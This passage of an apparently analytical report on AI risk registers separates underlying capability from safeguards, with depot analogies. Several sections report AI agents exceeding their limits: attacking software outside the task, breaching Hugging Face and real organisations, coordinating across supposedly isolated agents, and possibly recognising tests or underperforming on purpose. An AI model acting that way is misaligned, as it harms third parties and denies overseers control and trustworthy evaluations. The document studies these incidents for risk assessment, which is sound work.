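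Anthropic's documents separate capability from safeguards most clearly in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the two products as one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. A risk register should give the two products the same capability rating but different residual ratings, and anything testers learn about the abilities of one applies to the other.

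### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cybersecurity rating it had ever assigned. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, explains that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This capability meets the Critical threshold. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

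Astra's "Critical" rating describes its capability, and its refusals are safeguards, so the two are compatible. Readers who take the rating as the risk left after safeguards will overestimate the danger from the public product. But anyone who sees the product refuse a request and concludes that Astra can't do the work will underestimate what someone could get by stealing the model or jailbreaking it.

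OpenAI also controls risk by limiting who can use a model. It gave the same Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, and released it in November only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. These customers are supposed to get the dangerous abilities, so refusals can't reduce the risk as much. The residual risk depends more on whether OpenAI chose the customers well and whether they protect their accounts.

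Tests with the safeguards off support the capability rating. In December 2026, AISI reported results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra took control of the target in all 11 completed runs, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78% at the 95% confidence level, so the result on this network is not in doubt.

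It is less clear how far the result applies to real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. No security team was watching the network, some standard protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and unlike most real ones. On the other hand, better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could have improved the models' performance. In an earlier outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model improved substantially on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none at the elite level.

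### An unrequested attack with the classifiers off

A model can be able to attack and still follow its instructions. AISI tested this before Astra's release by giving models a security task in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. When AISI made the limits explicit in the instructions, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

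A model completes an attack only if it attempts one and succeeds, so the rates combine propensity with capability. If Astra and Sol each began an attack in 60% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in about half of its attempts and Sol in about a tenth, which would mean Astra is only more skilful. If both succeeded in half of their attempts, Astra would have begun an attack in 58% of runs and Sol in 13%, which would mean Astra is much more likely to try to exceed its limits. To distinguish these cases, an assessor needs the number of attacks begun as well as the number completed.

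Either way, the classifiers would have had more attacks to stop with Astra than with Sol. If they missed 1% of such attacks, about 0.29% of Astra's runs in this simulation would end in a completed attack, compared with 0.06% of Sol's. To bring Astra down to Sol's level, OpenAI would have to cut the miss rate to about 0.2%. The test did not measure the actual miss rate, because AISI had turned the classifiers off. Its runs were also designed to offer temptations, so they are not typical of everyday use.

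Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its own judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. A human supervisor might have prevented some of the attacks by answering "no", but the 29.2% was measured without one.

OpenAI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI and AISI used different tasks, and a model may respect a clearly named target in one setting but interpret vaguer instructions loosely in another. OpenAI's 0% is therefore encouraging for tasks like its own, but it does not establish Astra's propensity in general. AISI's result is enough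 to reject a claim that Astra stays within its limits without safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent evaluators of the company's models, covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their work could show whether the two rankings differ because of the tasks or because of something in the models.

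### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best direct test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology found no clear benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or the internet alone for tasks that together represented the main steps of a virology procedure. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

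Those percentages correspond to four people and five people. With so few successes, the result is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make the work easy for beginners, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit that would matter if many people tried.

The trial is also old for this field. Its participants used models from before Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Astra, so it cannot support a claim that any of them lacks the capability. In December 2025, by contrast, AISI reported that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond their reach. The two findings may differ because of the tasks, the help on offer or the models. An assessor could enter the trial in a register as an estimate of capability in mid-2025 and mark it as expired.

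### Filtering training data and training refusals

Developers can reduce a model's dangerous abilities by leaving material out of its training, or they can train a capable model to refuse. Both approaches may produce the same answer to a dangerous question, but the first lowers the underlying risk while the second adds a control.

Refusal training is a safeguard. Google lists it among its deployment mitigations and warns that someone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove any safeguards trained into it. A user without the weights can look for a jailbreak instead. An estimate of underlying misuse risk should therefore assume the refusals are gone. To measure this risk, Anthropic sometimes tests a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has reduced safety training. In a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly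 less capable than Mythos 5.1.

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data lowers the underlying risk, as removing a toxic solvent from a factory does, provided that the model really lacks the ability. A jailbreak cannot release knowledge that the model never learned. But the model may infer the missing facts from others it has learned, find them on the web, or learn them later if somebody retrains it on the material. Filtering can also remove knowledge that doctors or security staff need.

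To classify the filtered model, evaluators can turn off its refusals, give it a search tool and see whether the ability returns. They can then retrain a copy on the missing material and record how much effort that takes. If it takes little, the filter offers little protection against someone who steals the weights, although it still limits what ordinary users can get from the hosted model, whose weights they cannot change. In that case, a risk register could show lower underlying risk for the hosted service but no reduction for stolen weights.

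Anthropic tried a related approach with Claude Opus 5 by avoiding training on cyber tasks. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model could not chain together many exploits as Mythos 5 could, and that its classifiers could interrupt users 85% less often than Fable's. The weaker ability was a proper reason to relax the safeguard against it. But he judged Opus 5 closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8 on the dangerous tasks, and suspected that its smaller size explained part of the remaining gap. General programming skill probably carries over to attacking software, which makes this ability hard to leave out.

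He predicted that the approach would not work for long. Opus 5.5 came out two months later and matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on all the reported cyber tests. A lighter safeguard that suited Opus 5 would have needed a new justification for Opus 5.5. Anthropic instead chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when they are being tested, which weakens claims of low capability and low propensity. A model might deliberately perform badly, or behave well only when it detects a test. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. AISI called the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its test with classifiers off.

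Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. The rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of bad behaviour at about 0.3%. If the model recognised 900 of these as tests and would have behaved well in them regardless of how it behaves elsewhere, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%.

The problem can make a model's measured capability too low but not too high, because a model can fail on purpose but cannot fake breaking into a network. Measurements of propensity can be wrong in either direction. A model that recognises a simulation may behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. AISI's 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to what Astra would do outside the simulation.

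## Judging catastrophic AI risk across companies and countries

A developer can correctly report that the risk from its own model has fallen while the risk to society rises. An attacker who fails with one company's model can try another's, so a government has to consider all the available models together.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm one model adds, given the other models people can already use. Google may consider it when deciding whether the misuse risk left after safeguards is acceptable for an external release. Google reasons in its framework that if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

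That is reasonable for a single release, because blocking a request achieves little if the same help is freely available elsewhere. It becomes a problem when several developers reason this way. Suppose 1,000 people a year want an AI model's help with a serious attack, and 2% of those who get help succeed. All 1,000 try every capable public model, and each company's safeguards work independently. Company A's safeguards stop 95% of them.

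| Capable public models | Expected attacks a year | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| A, and B stopping 50% | 10.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | – |
| A, and B and C each stopping 50% | 15.25 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| A, and B and C with no safeguards | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Company B releases its model, the number of attacks that A's model adds falls by half, although A has changed nothing and the total has risen tenfold. In the last row, each company can truthfully report that its model adds no risk, because anyone who lost access to it would use another, yet society still faces 20 attacks a year. Each model looks harmless when judged separately, just as each of the worker's two safety lines looked worthless.

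No company in the last row can reduce the total by acting alone. If B and C both adopted safeguards as good as A's, expected attacks would fall to about 2.9 a year. Google acknowledges this problem in its framework's overview, writing that its mitigations would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

Google also compares its security with other developers' when it judges whether a model's weights are secure enough. Staff may accept security below the recommended level if it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. A whole industry could pass that test with weak security. However, Google does not list the comparison with other public models among the considerations for its AI research and misalignment thresholds. That omission makes sense, because a second model that might escape human control adds to the danger from the first.

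A rival's release can therefore make a model acceptable without changing the model's inherent risk. For misuse, Google measures inherent risk against a world without generative AI. An auditor who sees a model accepted because of a rival's release should ask for the risk figure calculated without the rival's model. A government needs the total risk from all models, because the companies' marginal figures in the last row add up to zero.

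### How long one company's safeguards protect society

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, are the most likely to have few working safeguards. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and can monitor users, ban accounts and repair a safeguard that fails. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

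Open models have so far trailed the best closed ones, and this lag roughly indicates how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from becoming widely available. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests. In October 2025 its estimate was three months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a slight widening, but the uncertainty range for a single model can be wider than 8 points, so the lag may not have grown.

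In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber attacks, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It tested two Chinese models on 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was already behind the frontier, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on this test.

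The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Barry's more recent *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a newer model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind. That figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

An assessor can use the lag between closed and open models to estimate how long a risk register should give credit for one company's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which is rated Critical for cybersecurity, reached its first customers in September 2026. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, open models with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. OpenAI's refusals would then do little to limit what people could do with AI overall, although they would still limit the use of Astra. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models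 will repeat the largest recent jumps in closed models' cyber abilities, so the assessor should revise the dates whenever a new open model is tested.

The lag is also measured with safeguards off, which can make closed models look more dangerous to the public than open ones. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest public closed models have done so six or seven times in ten. But the institutes had switched off the American models' system-level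 safeguards, which are on in the public versions, and Kimi K3 helped without resistance.

A model's usefulness to an attacker depends on what it can still do despite its safeguards. If a closed model completes 65% of such attacks without safeguards, and its safeguards block 95% of attempts, an attacker succeeds about 3% of the time. Kimi K3's one success in ten runs would make it more useful, provided the attacker can't keep trying until the closed model's safeguards fail. The two models would be equally useful if the safeguards blocked about 85% of attempts. One success in ten runs is weak evidence, and the simulation had no active defenders, but the less capable model could easily pose the greater public risk.

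Price also affects the number of attempts. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run of the network test cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheaper model may therefore produce more successful attacks even if each attempt is less likely to succeed.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed models can strengthen their systems before similar abilities spread. If they repair half the flaws that an open model could have exploited, the underlying risk is lower when that model arrives, whatever safeguards it has. If they do nothing, the lag only postpones the danger. Publishing a fix can also give attackers a way to exploit the flaw before users install the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox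 security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A register should therefore record how many important systems their owners have repaired, as well as how many months of preparation time remain.

Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week, while defenders such as hospitals adapt more slowly. Their disagreement is partly about exposure. When attackers and defenders get the same model, a technology company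 with skilled staff may be safer overall while a hospital with old equipment may be less safe, so one national figure for the effect of open models would hide who bears the risk.

Officials have focused mainly on closed models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones. A government that built its register from those reviews would have good information on the models with the most safeguards but little on those with the fewest.

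### The 2026 incidents as precursors

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face fended off the attack, but only with considerable effort. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. AISI found that models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. None of these events caused catastrophic harm, so a register can treat them as precursors, as the NRC does with events at nuclear plants.

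One reading of these incidents is that the underlying hazard is growing. Models can now attack real systems and, in at least some conditions, do so without being asked. The other reading is that the tests were at fault. Developers told models to practise attacks, reduced the usual safeguards to measure ability, and then failed to seal the test off from the internet. On this account, the incidents are failures of containment and provide little evidence about how the models behave in ordinary use.

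The count of incidents cannot decide between these readings, because several factors feed into it:

incidents = test runs × share of runs with faulty containment × chance the agent goes outside the test

Suppose a developer carried out 10,000 runs last year, containment was faulty in 1% of them, and agents went outside it in 2% of those. The developer would expect two incidents. This year it has 20. It may have carried out 100,000 runs of the same kind, made containment errors in 10% of runs, or used agents that go outside faulty containment 20% of the time. The first would mean more exposure, the second worse controls, and only the third more dangerous agents.

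Dating incidents by when they became public can also make them look more clustered than they were. A register that filed Anthropic's breaches under July, when the public heard of them, would show a sudden cluster, although the breaches themselves were more spread out. Developers also look harder for old incidents after a famous one, which raises the count.

The following measurements would help to separate the two readings.

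| Measurement | If the hazard is growing | If faulty tests explain the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new models run in the same faulty set-up | New models go outside more often | Old and new models go outside about equally often |
| Share of tests with a containment fault | Roughly steady | Rising |
| Attempts to go outside in ordinary use, including blocked ones | Rising | Rare |
| The same task with the limits clearly stated | Many agents still go outside | Hardly any do |

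AISI has already made one comparison of the kind in the top row. With the cyber classifiers off, each newer OpenAI model it tested completed out-of-scope attacks more often than the one before. The set-up was the same for every model, so a badly built test cannot easily explain the rise, which is the best evidence so far that the hazard has grown. However, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own test, so a second laboratory should repeat the comparison before anyone treats the trend as settled.

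The 10 runs in 122 are less informative about a trend. The rate is 8%, with a 95% range of about 4 to 15% if the runs were independent. It isn't comparable with the results of the classifier-off test because the tasks and the definition of a bad outcome differed. Repeating the 122 runs with each new model would be more useful than another test with a new design.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack probably didn't act independently. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Counting this as 700 demands would exaggerate how often such attacks begin, just as counting six demands when one storm overfills six tanks would. It would also miss a failure of the controls, which apparently let one agent's misbehaviour spread to others. A safety calculation that multiplies the failure probabilities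 of many separate agents assumes this doesn't happen.

METR also judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test scored them, which fits either reading. That motive might disappear in ordinary use, where nothing is scored. But developers train agents by scoring their work, and a habit of breaking rules to learn about the score could carry over to any task an agent believes will be graded.

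Even if every incident began with a mistake by the testers, what the agents did next is still evidence of risk. The mistakes removed a control, and the incidents are a small sample of the risk without it. Businesses that use agents will make configuration mistakes too, probably with less expertise than the laboratories. The incidents are enough to reject a rating that relies on perfect containment, or on agents staying within their limits when containment fails. To claim that the danger has grown by a particular factor, an assessor would need the numbers of runs and faults, which the developers hold.

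### How the UK registers treat AI

AI has no separate entry on the grid of likelihood and impact in the UK's risk register. The government scores only acute, or sudden, risks from 1 to 5. It treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. In an earlier edition, the Cabinet Office said it had left out chronic risks to keep the register usable for emergency planners.

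The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, including the effects of AI's use and capability. The government argues that traditional probability-based assessments work less well for systemic, long-lasting problems. For each risk, officials instead summarise the present evidence, use workshops and scenarios to explore possible futures, and map how the risk might interact with others. The analysis also lists example mitigations, which may not be current policy. The government plans a new edition before the end of the present Parliament.

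This approach avoids false precision. Nobody has a record from which to calculate the yearly chance that AI disrupts the labour market, so a score of 3 for that risk would mean little. But without a score, nobody can use the published analysis to check whether the danger or the controls have changed between editions.

AI also affects the scored risks indirectly. Each time the register is updated, the UK government requires the departments responsible for acute risks to show how chronic risks, including AI, make those acute risks worse. Its example is cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. If AI doubled the number of serious attempts while better defences halved the share that succeeded, the cyber rating would stay the same and a reader would see neither change.

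Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, doesn't fit the chronic category well because it could begin suddenly. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not promise that it would. He replied that the 2025 register mentions AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's own AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, but he gave no scores for them. The guide to the 2026 register, published in July, still classes AI as chronic, and none of the new entries it describes is a loss-of-control scenario.

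On the same day, the technology department was asked how it defines loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. In another answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) gave no definition but described AISI's research into abilities that could help AI evade human control and into models' propensity for misaligned actions. These are two of the three factors behind a model's rating, so the government is collecting some of the right evidence. But two departments with different definitions could record different scores for the same danger, and a later change of definition could look like progress.

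The chronic label also affects what officials emphasise. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year, discusses AI under longer-term challenges and mentions jobs, social trust, cyber attacks and deepfakes. An emergency planner could read that passage and the whole grid without learning that another department keeps scenarios for losing control of an AI system. One remedy would be to keep gradual effects in the chronic analysis and give any scenario that would need an emergency response its own acute entry, even if the range for its likelihood is wide.

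### An Australian survey of hazards and government measures

Australian researchers have shown that UK-style scores for AI are at least possible. According to The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), they applied the UK method to five threats and asked 64 experts in AI and governance for ratings. The experts estimated the chance that each threat would cause at least moderate harm (more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in economic cost) within five years, and how severe that harm would be. They separately rated whether current government measures were adequate.

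The experts' top priority was the risk of AI giving more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as making biological weapons or launching advanced cyber attacks. They put the chance of this happening at 40 to 50%, and estimated that it would cause 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year if it did. They gave loss of control a 10 to 20% chance. Depending on the threat, 78 to 93% of them called government measures inadequate.

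Asking about adequacy separately from likelihood makes a later survey easier to interpret. If the experts' estimate of likelihood fell but they still thought government measures inadequate, better measures would be an unlikely explanation. If their opinion of the measures had also improved, better measures might explain the drop.

The separation is incomplete, though. An expert who estimates the chance of harm in the next five years must assume what governments and developers will do in that time, and experts may make different assumptions. The adequacy rating is also an opinion about measures that nobody tested. When 93% of experts call a measure inadequate, that does not mean it would fail 93% of the time.

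Comparisons with the British grid also need adjusting, because the UK assesses malicious acts over two years and the survey used five years for every threat. If the yearly rate is constant, a 40 to 50% chance over five years becomes 18 to 24% over two. Misuse of dangerous capabilities would then rate 4 for likelihood instead of 5, the same as loss of control, which counts as an accident and keeps its five-year period. The threshold for moderate harm is also far below a catastrophe. The 10 to 20% is the chance of more than nine deaths or the equivalent cost, so it should not be quoted as the chance of a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

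### Forecasts, restraint and pauses

A forecast of catastrophe has the same ambiguity as a risk score. It combines how dangerous AI would be if developers pressed ahead with how likely they are to be stopped or slowed. Suppose a forecaster expects a 30% chance of catastrophe by some date if progress is unrestrained and 5% if governments or developers impose strong restraint. The forecaster thinks restraint has a 20% chance. The unconditional forecast is

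0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

Then a serious incident occurs, and a leading developer pauses training. The forecaster now thinks strong restraint is much more likely. The incident has also shown that the technology is more dangerous than the forecaster had believed.

| | Chance of restraint | Catastrophe if unrestrained | Catastrophe if restrained | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 20% | 30% | 5% | 25% |
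| During the pause | 60% | 40% | 5% | 19% |
| If the pause collapses | 10% | 40% | 5% | 36.5% |

The unconditional forecast falls from 25% to 19%, even though the estimated danger of unrestrained progress has risen by a third. A newspaper could report that forecasters have become less worried about AI. If a government relaxed its rules in response, it would remove the reason for the fall, and the forecast would rise to 36.5%.

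The forecast conditional on unrestrained progress is the closest measure here of underlying risk, and a register should include it alongside the unconditional forecast. The forecasting question has to define "unrestrained", because the figure would be much higher if the word meant no safeguards at all than if it meant only that nobody pauses.

A pause can lower the underlying risk if it permanently prevents a more dangerous model from being built. A temporary pause only delays that model, and existing models stay as capable as they were. Competitors may also keep working. If the leading developer stopped for three months while open-weight developers continued at the same pace, their lag of 4 to 7 months behind the leader would shrink to 1 to 4 months. Society would have more time before the leader's next model, but less time between that model and its unprotected equivalent. The lag would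 shrink by less if developers who learn from the leader's outputs also slowed down, as they might.

Forecasts conditional on a pause are easy to misread in another way, because pauses are more likely when something has gone wrong. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe. If it is very dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 40% without a pause and 20% with one. If it is fairly safe, those chances are 4% and 2%. A pause halves the risk in both cases. But developers pause 80% of the time when AI is very dangerous and only 10% of the time when it is fairly safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 18% given a pause and about 11% given no pause. A reader could conclude that pausing causes catastrophes, just as hospital data could suggest that intensive care kills patients. To learn what a pause achieves, survey designers should ask about one imposed for reasons unrelated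 to new evidence of danger.

Nobody can check a conditional forecast if its condition never comes about. If governments restrain AI, no one will find out whether the 40% was right, so forecasters might exaggerate the danger or play it down without being found out. Forecasters could partly address this by also answering questions about measurements that somebody will take whether or not there is a pause, such as how often the next model will leave its authorised limits in AISI's test with the classifiers off. If a forecaster keeps getting those wrong, there is less reason to believe their forecast of catastrophe.

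## Recording the result and deciding whether to relax a control

A risk score is hard to interpret unless the register also records the baseline, the tests and the causes behind it, and most registers have no room for these.

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute, recommends a short register for managers, backed by a longer record for each risk. Its model record has separate spaces for the exposure before controls, the exposure expected after controls, and the exposure measured once the controls are in place, so readers can tell a planned improvement from a real one. It also has spaces for dependencies and a follow-up date, but none for the last test of each control, the risk if the main control failed, or the cause of the latest change. The fields below add these items, because without them a reader can see that exposure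 fell but not why.

| Field | What the assessor writes |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The controls assumed absent, and any assumed to stay |
| Underlying risk and trend | Expected events a year at that baseline, with a range, now and at the last review |
| Each control | The share of demands it misses, its last test, and anything it shares with other controls |
| Residual risk | Expected events a year with the controls as they now perform |
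| Risk with the main control failed | Expected events a year without the control that matters most |
| Cause of the latest change | Which factors moved and by how much, with corrections and changes of method listed separately |
| Confidence | How good the evidence is for each figure |
| Date of review | A date, and the events that would bring it forward |

### An entry for misuse of an AI model

Assessors of the most capable AI models have few standards to draw on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI risk standards predate such models and deal with narrow systems. The entry below is invented and concerns a model that customers use over the internet. Its ranges are meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

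| Field | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Feared event | A user carries out a serious cyber attack with the model's help | Same |
| Baseline | Refusals, classifier and account monitoring absent; weights not stolen | Same |
| Attempts a year | 200 (100 to 400) | 400 (200 to 800) |
| Chance that an unhindered attempt works | 1% (0.5 to 2%) | 2% (1 to 4%) |
| Underlying risk, attacks a year | 2 (0.8 to 5) | 8 (3 to 21), rising |
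| Residual risk, attacks a year | 0.1 (0.03 to 0.3) | 0.02 (0.005 to 0.09), falling |
| Risk with the classifier failed | 0.5 (0.2 to 1.4) | 2 (0.7 to 6) |
| Cause of the latest change | – | Attempts × 2, model's ability × 2, classifier's misses ÷ 20 |
| Confidence | Low for attempts, moderate for the rest | Same |
| Next review | – | 1 June, or on a new model version, a new jailbreak or a classifier change |

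The entry also needs a line for each control, giving the percentage of attempts it missed out of those that got past the controls above it.

| Control | A year ago | Now | Latest test | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 50% | 50% | January, outside testers: 1,200 of 2,400 attacks got through | Each retraining of the model may weaken them |
| Classifier | 20% | 1% | January, same testers: 12 of those 1,200 got through | Runs on a single group of servers |
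| Account monitoring | 50% | 50% | November, company staff: missed 20 of 40 planted accounts | Uses its own log, not the classifier's flags |

The likelihood rating on the UK's two-year scale for malicious acts has dropped from 4 to 3, and a board that saw only the rating might ask whether customers still need to put up with the classifier. The full entry shows that the underlying risk has quadrupled. The classifier's risk achievement worth, which is the factor by which losing it would multiply the residual risk, has risen from 5 to 100 in the past year.

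If the errors in the estimates are independent, there is about a 95% chance that the underlying risk rose and a 92% chance that the residual risk fell. The estimate of underlying risk is probably too low, because the company counted attempts while the safeguards were deterring some people.

Dependencies between controls can change the answer as much as the test results can. If the monitoring team worked only from the classifier's flags, a classifier failure would disable both controls and leave a risk of 4 attacks a year instead of 2.

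### Four combinations of danger and control

A manager can now act on the direction of the underlying risk and the tested strength of the controls.

| | Controls strong | Controls weak |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying risk falling | Consider relaxing a control, starting with the one that costs most for what it prevents | Repair the controls, or retire them openly if the danger no longer justifies them |
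| Underlying risk rising | Keep the controls, test them more often, and add one that fails for different reasons | Strengthen the controls now, and cut back the activity until they pass a test |

Underlying risk is rising and controls are strong for both the invented AI model and Site A, the depot where overfills doubled while the valve improved. Managers can easily misjudge this combination, because the low score makes it look safe to relax a control.

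At Site B, overfills have become rarer, but the controls still fail one time in five. The site's manager may be inclined to leave them unchanged, which would mean continuing to pay for poor protection.

Relaxing a control can be the right decision. FM magazine's *COSO shows how to put risk assessment into practice* (2012) quotes Patchin Curtis, co-author of a paper for COSO, an American body that publishes guidance on internal control. She describes the aim as keeping risks within set limits "without being over controlled". But a falling risk can still be too large, so the manager has to consider both its level and its direction.

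Official guidance can lead managers to give the wrong evidence. Under the Government Finance Function's *Good Practice Guide* (2021) on risk reporting in UK departments, anyone who proposes to close a risk, or to pass it down to a lower level of management, should summarise what the actions and controls have achieved. This summary shows that the controls worked, which is a reason to keep them. A proposal to close the risk should also show that the underlying risk has fallen, or that the controls will continue without senior managers' attention.

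### Comparing a control's cost with the loss it prevents

Suppose that a spill costs 1,000 units and that a depot's controls cost 5 units a year. Removing all protection adds an expected yearly loss of

cost of a spill × demands a year × (1 − probability of failure on demand)

| | Demands a year | Failure on demand | Loss added by removing all protection | Yearly cost of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
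| Site A | 1 | 2% | 980 | 5 |
| Site B | 0.1 | 20% | 80 | 5 |
| A third depot | 0.001 | 20% | 0.8 | 5 |

The controls are worth keeping at both original sites, although they prevent about twelve times as much loss at Site A as at Site B. Site B's manager could justify spending up to 18 more units a year to make the controls as reliable as Site A's. At the third depot, the controls cost about six times what they save, so they are no longer worth the cost.

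Smaller changes need their own calculation. If Site A tested its valve every two years instead of every year, the failure probability would double to 4% and the expected loss would rise by 20 a year. The site would save half a test a year, so the change would save money only if a test cost more than 40.

If the controls fail 20% of the time, the break-even point is 0.00625 demands a year, or one overfill in 160 years. By the rule of three, a single depot would need 480 years without an overfill to show from its record alone that its rate was below that. The third depot's manager therefore needs a physical reason to believe the estimate of 0.001, such as every delivery now coming in a lorry that carries less fuel than the tank has room for.

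British safety law can require employers to keep a control that costs more than it saves, because they must reduce risks as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP). UKOPA (2006), a group of British pipeline operators, quotes the court judgment behind this standard, which lets a risk remain only if the money, time and trouble of averting it are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The third depot may drop its controls if "gross" means three times the risk, but must keep them if it means ten times.

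HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis on its own, or as a way to undermine existing good practice. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* also rules out accepting a less protected option because it is much cheaper. As long as the third depot stores fuel in bulk and similar depots have cut-off valves, it would probably have to keep its own. In the same guidance, HSE tells operators to keep their measures under review as circumstances and technology change, so a depot that has really changed can argue that the old good practice no longer applies to it.

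### Withdrawing a control in stages

When the evidence favours relaxing a control but leaves some doubt, a manager can withdraw it in stages and watch the results. A company with 40 depots might start with four, leaving the valves installed but switched off so staff can turn them back on within an hour. If nothing goes wrong, the company could extend the trial to ten depots and later to the rest.

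The company should start measuring before it takes the first valve out of service. The UK government's *Orange Book* calls for monitoring before, during and after a risk is treated, and for choosing early warning indicators when the treatment is planned. For the depots, the best indicator is how close each delivery comes to overfilling the tank, since close calls happen more often than spills. The manager should also write down in advance which reading will end the trial.

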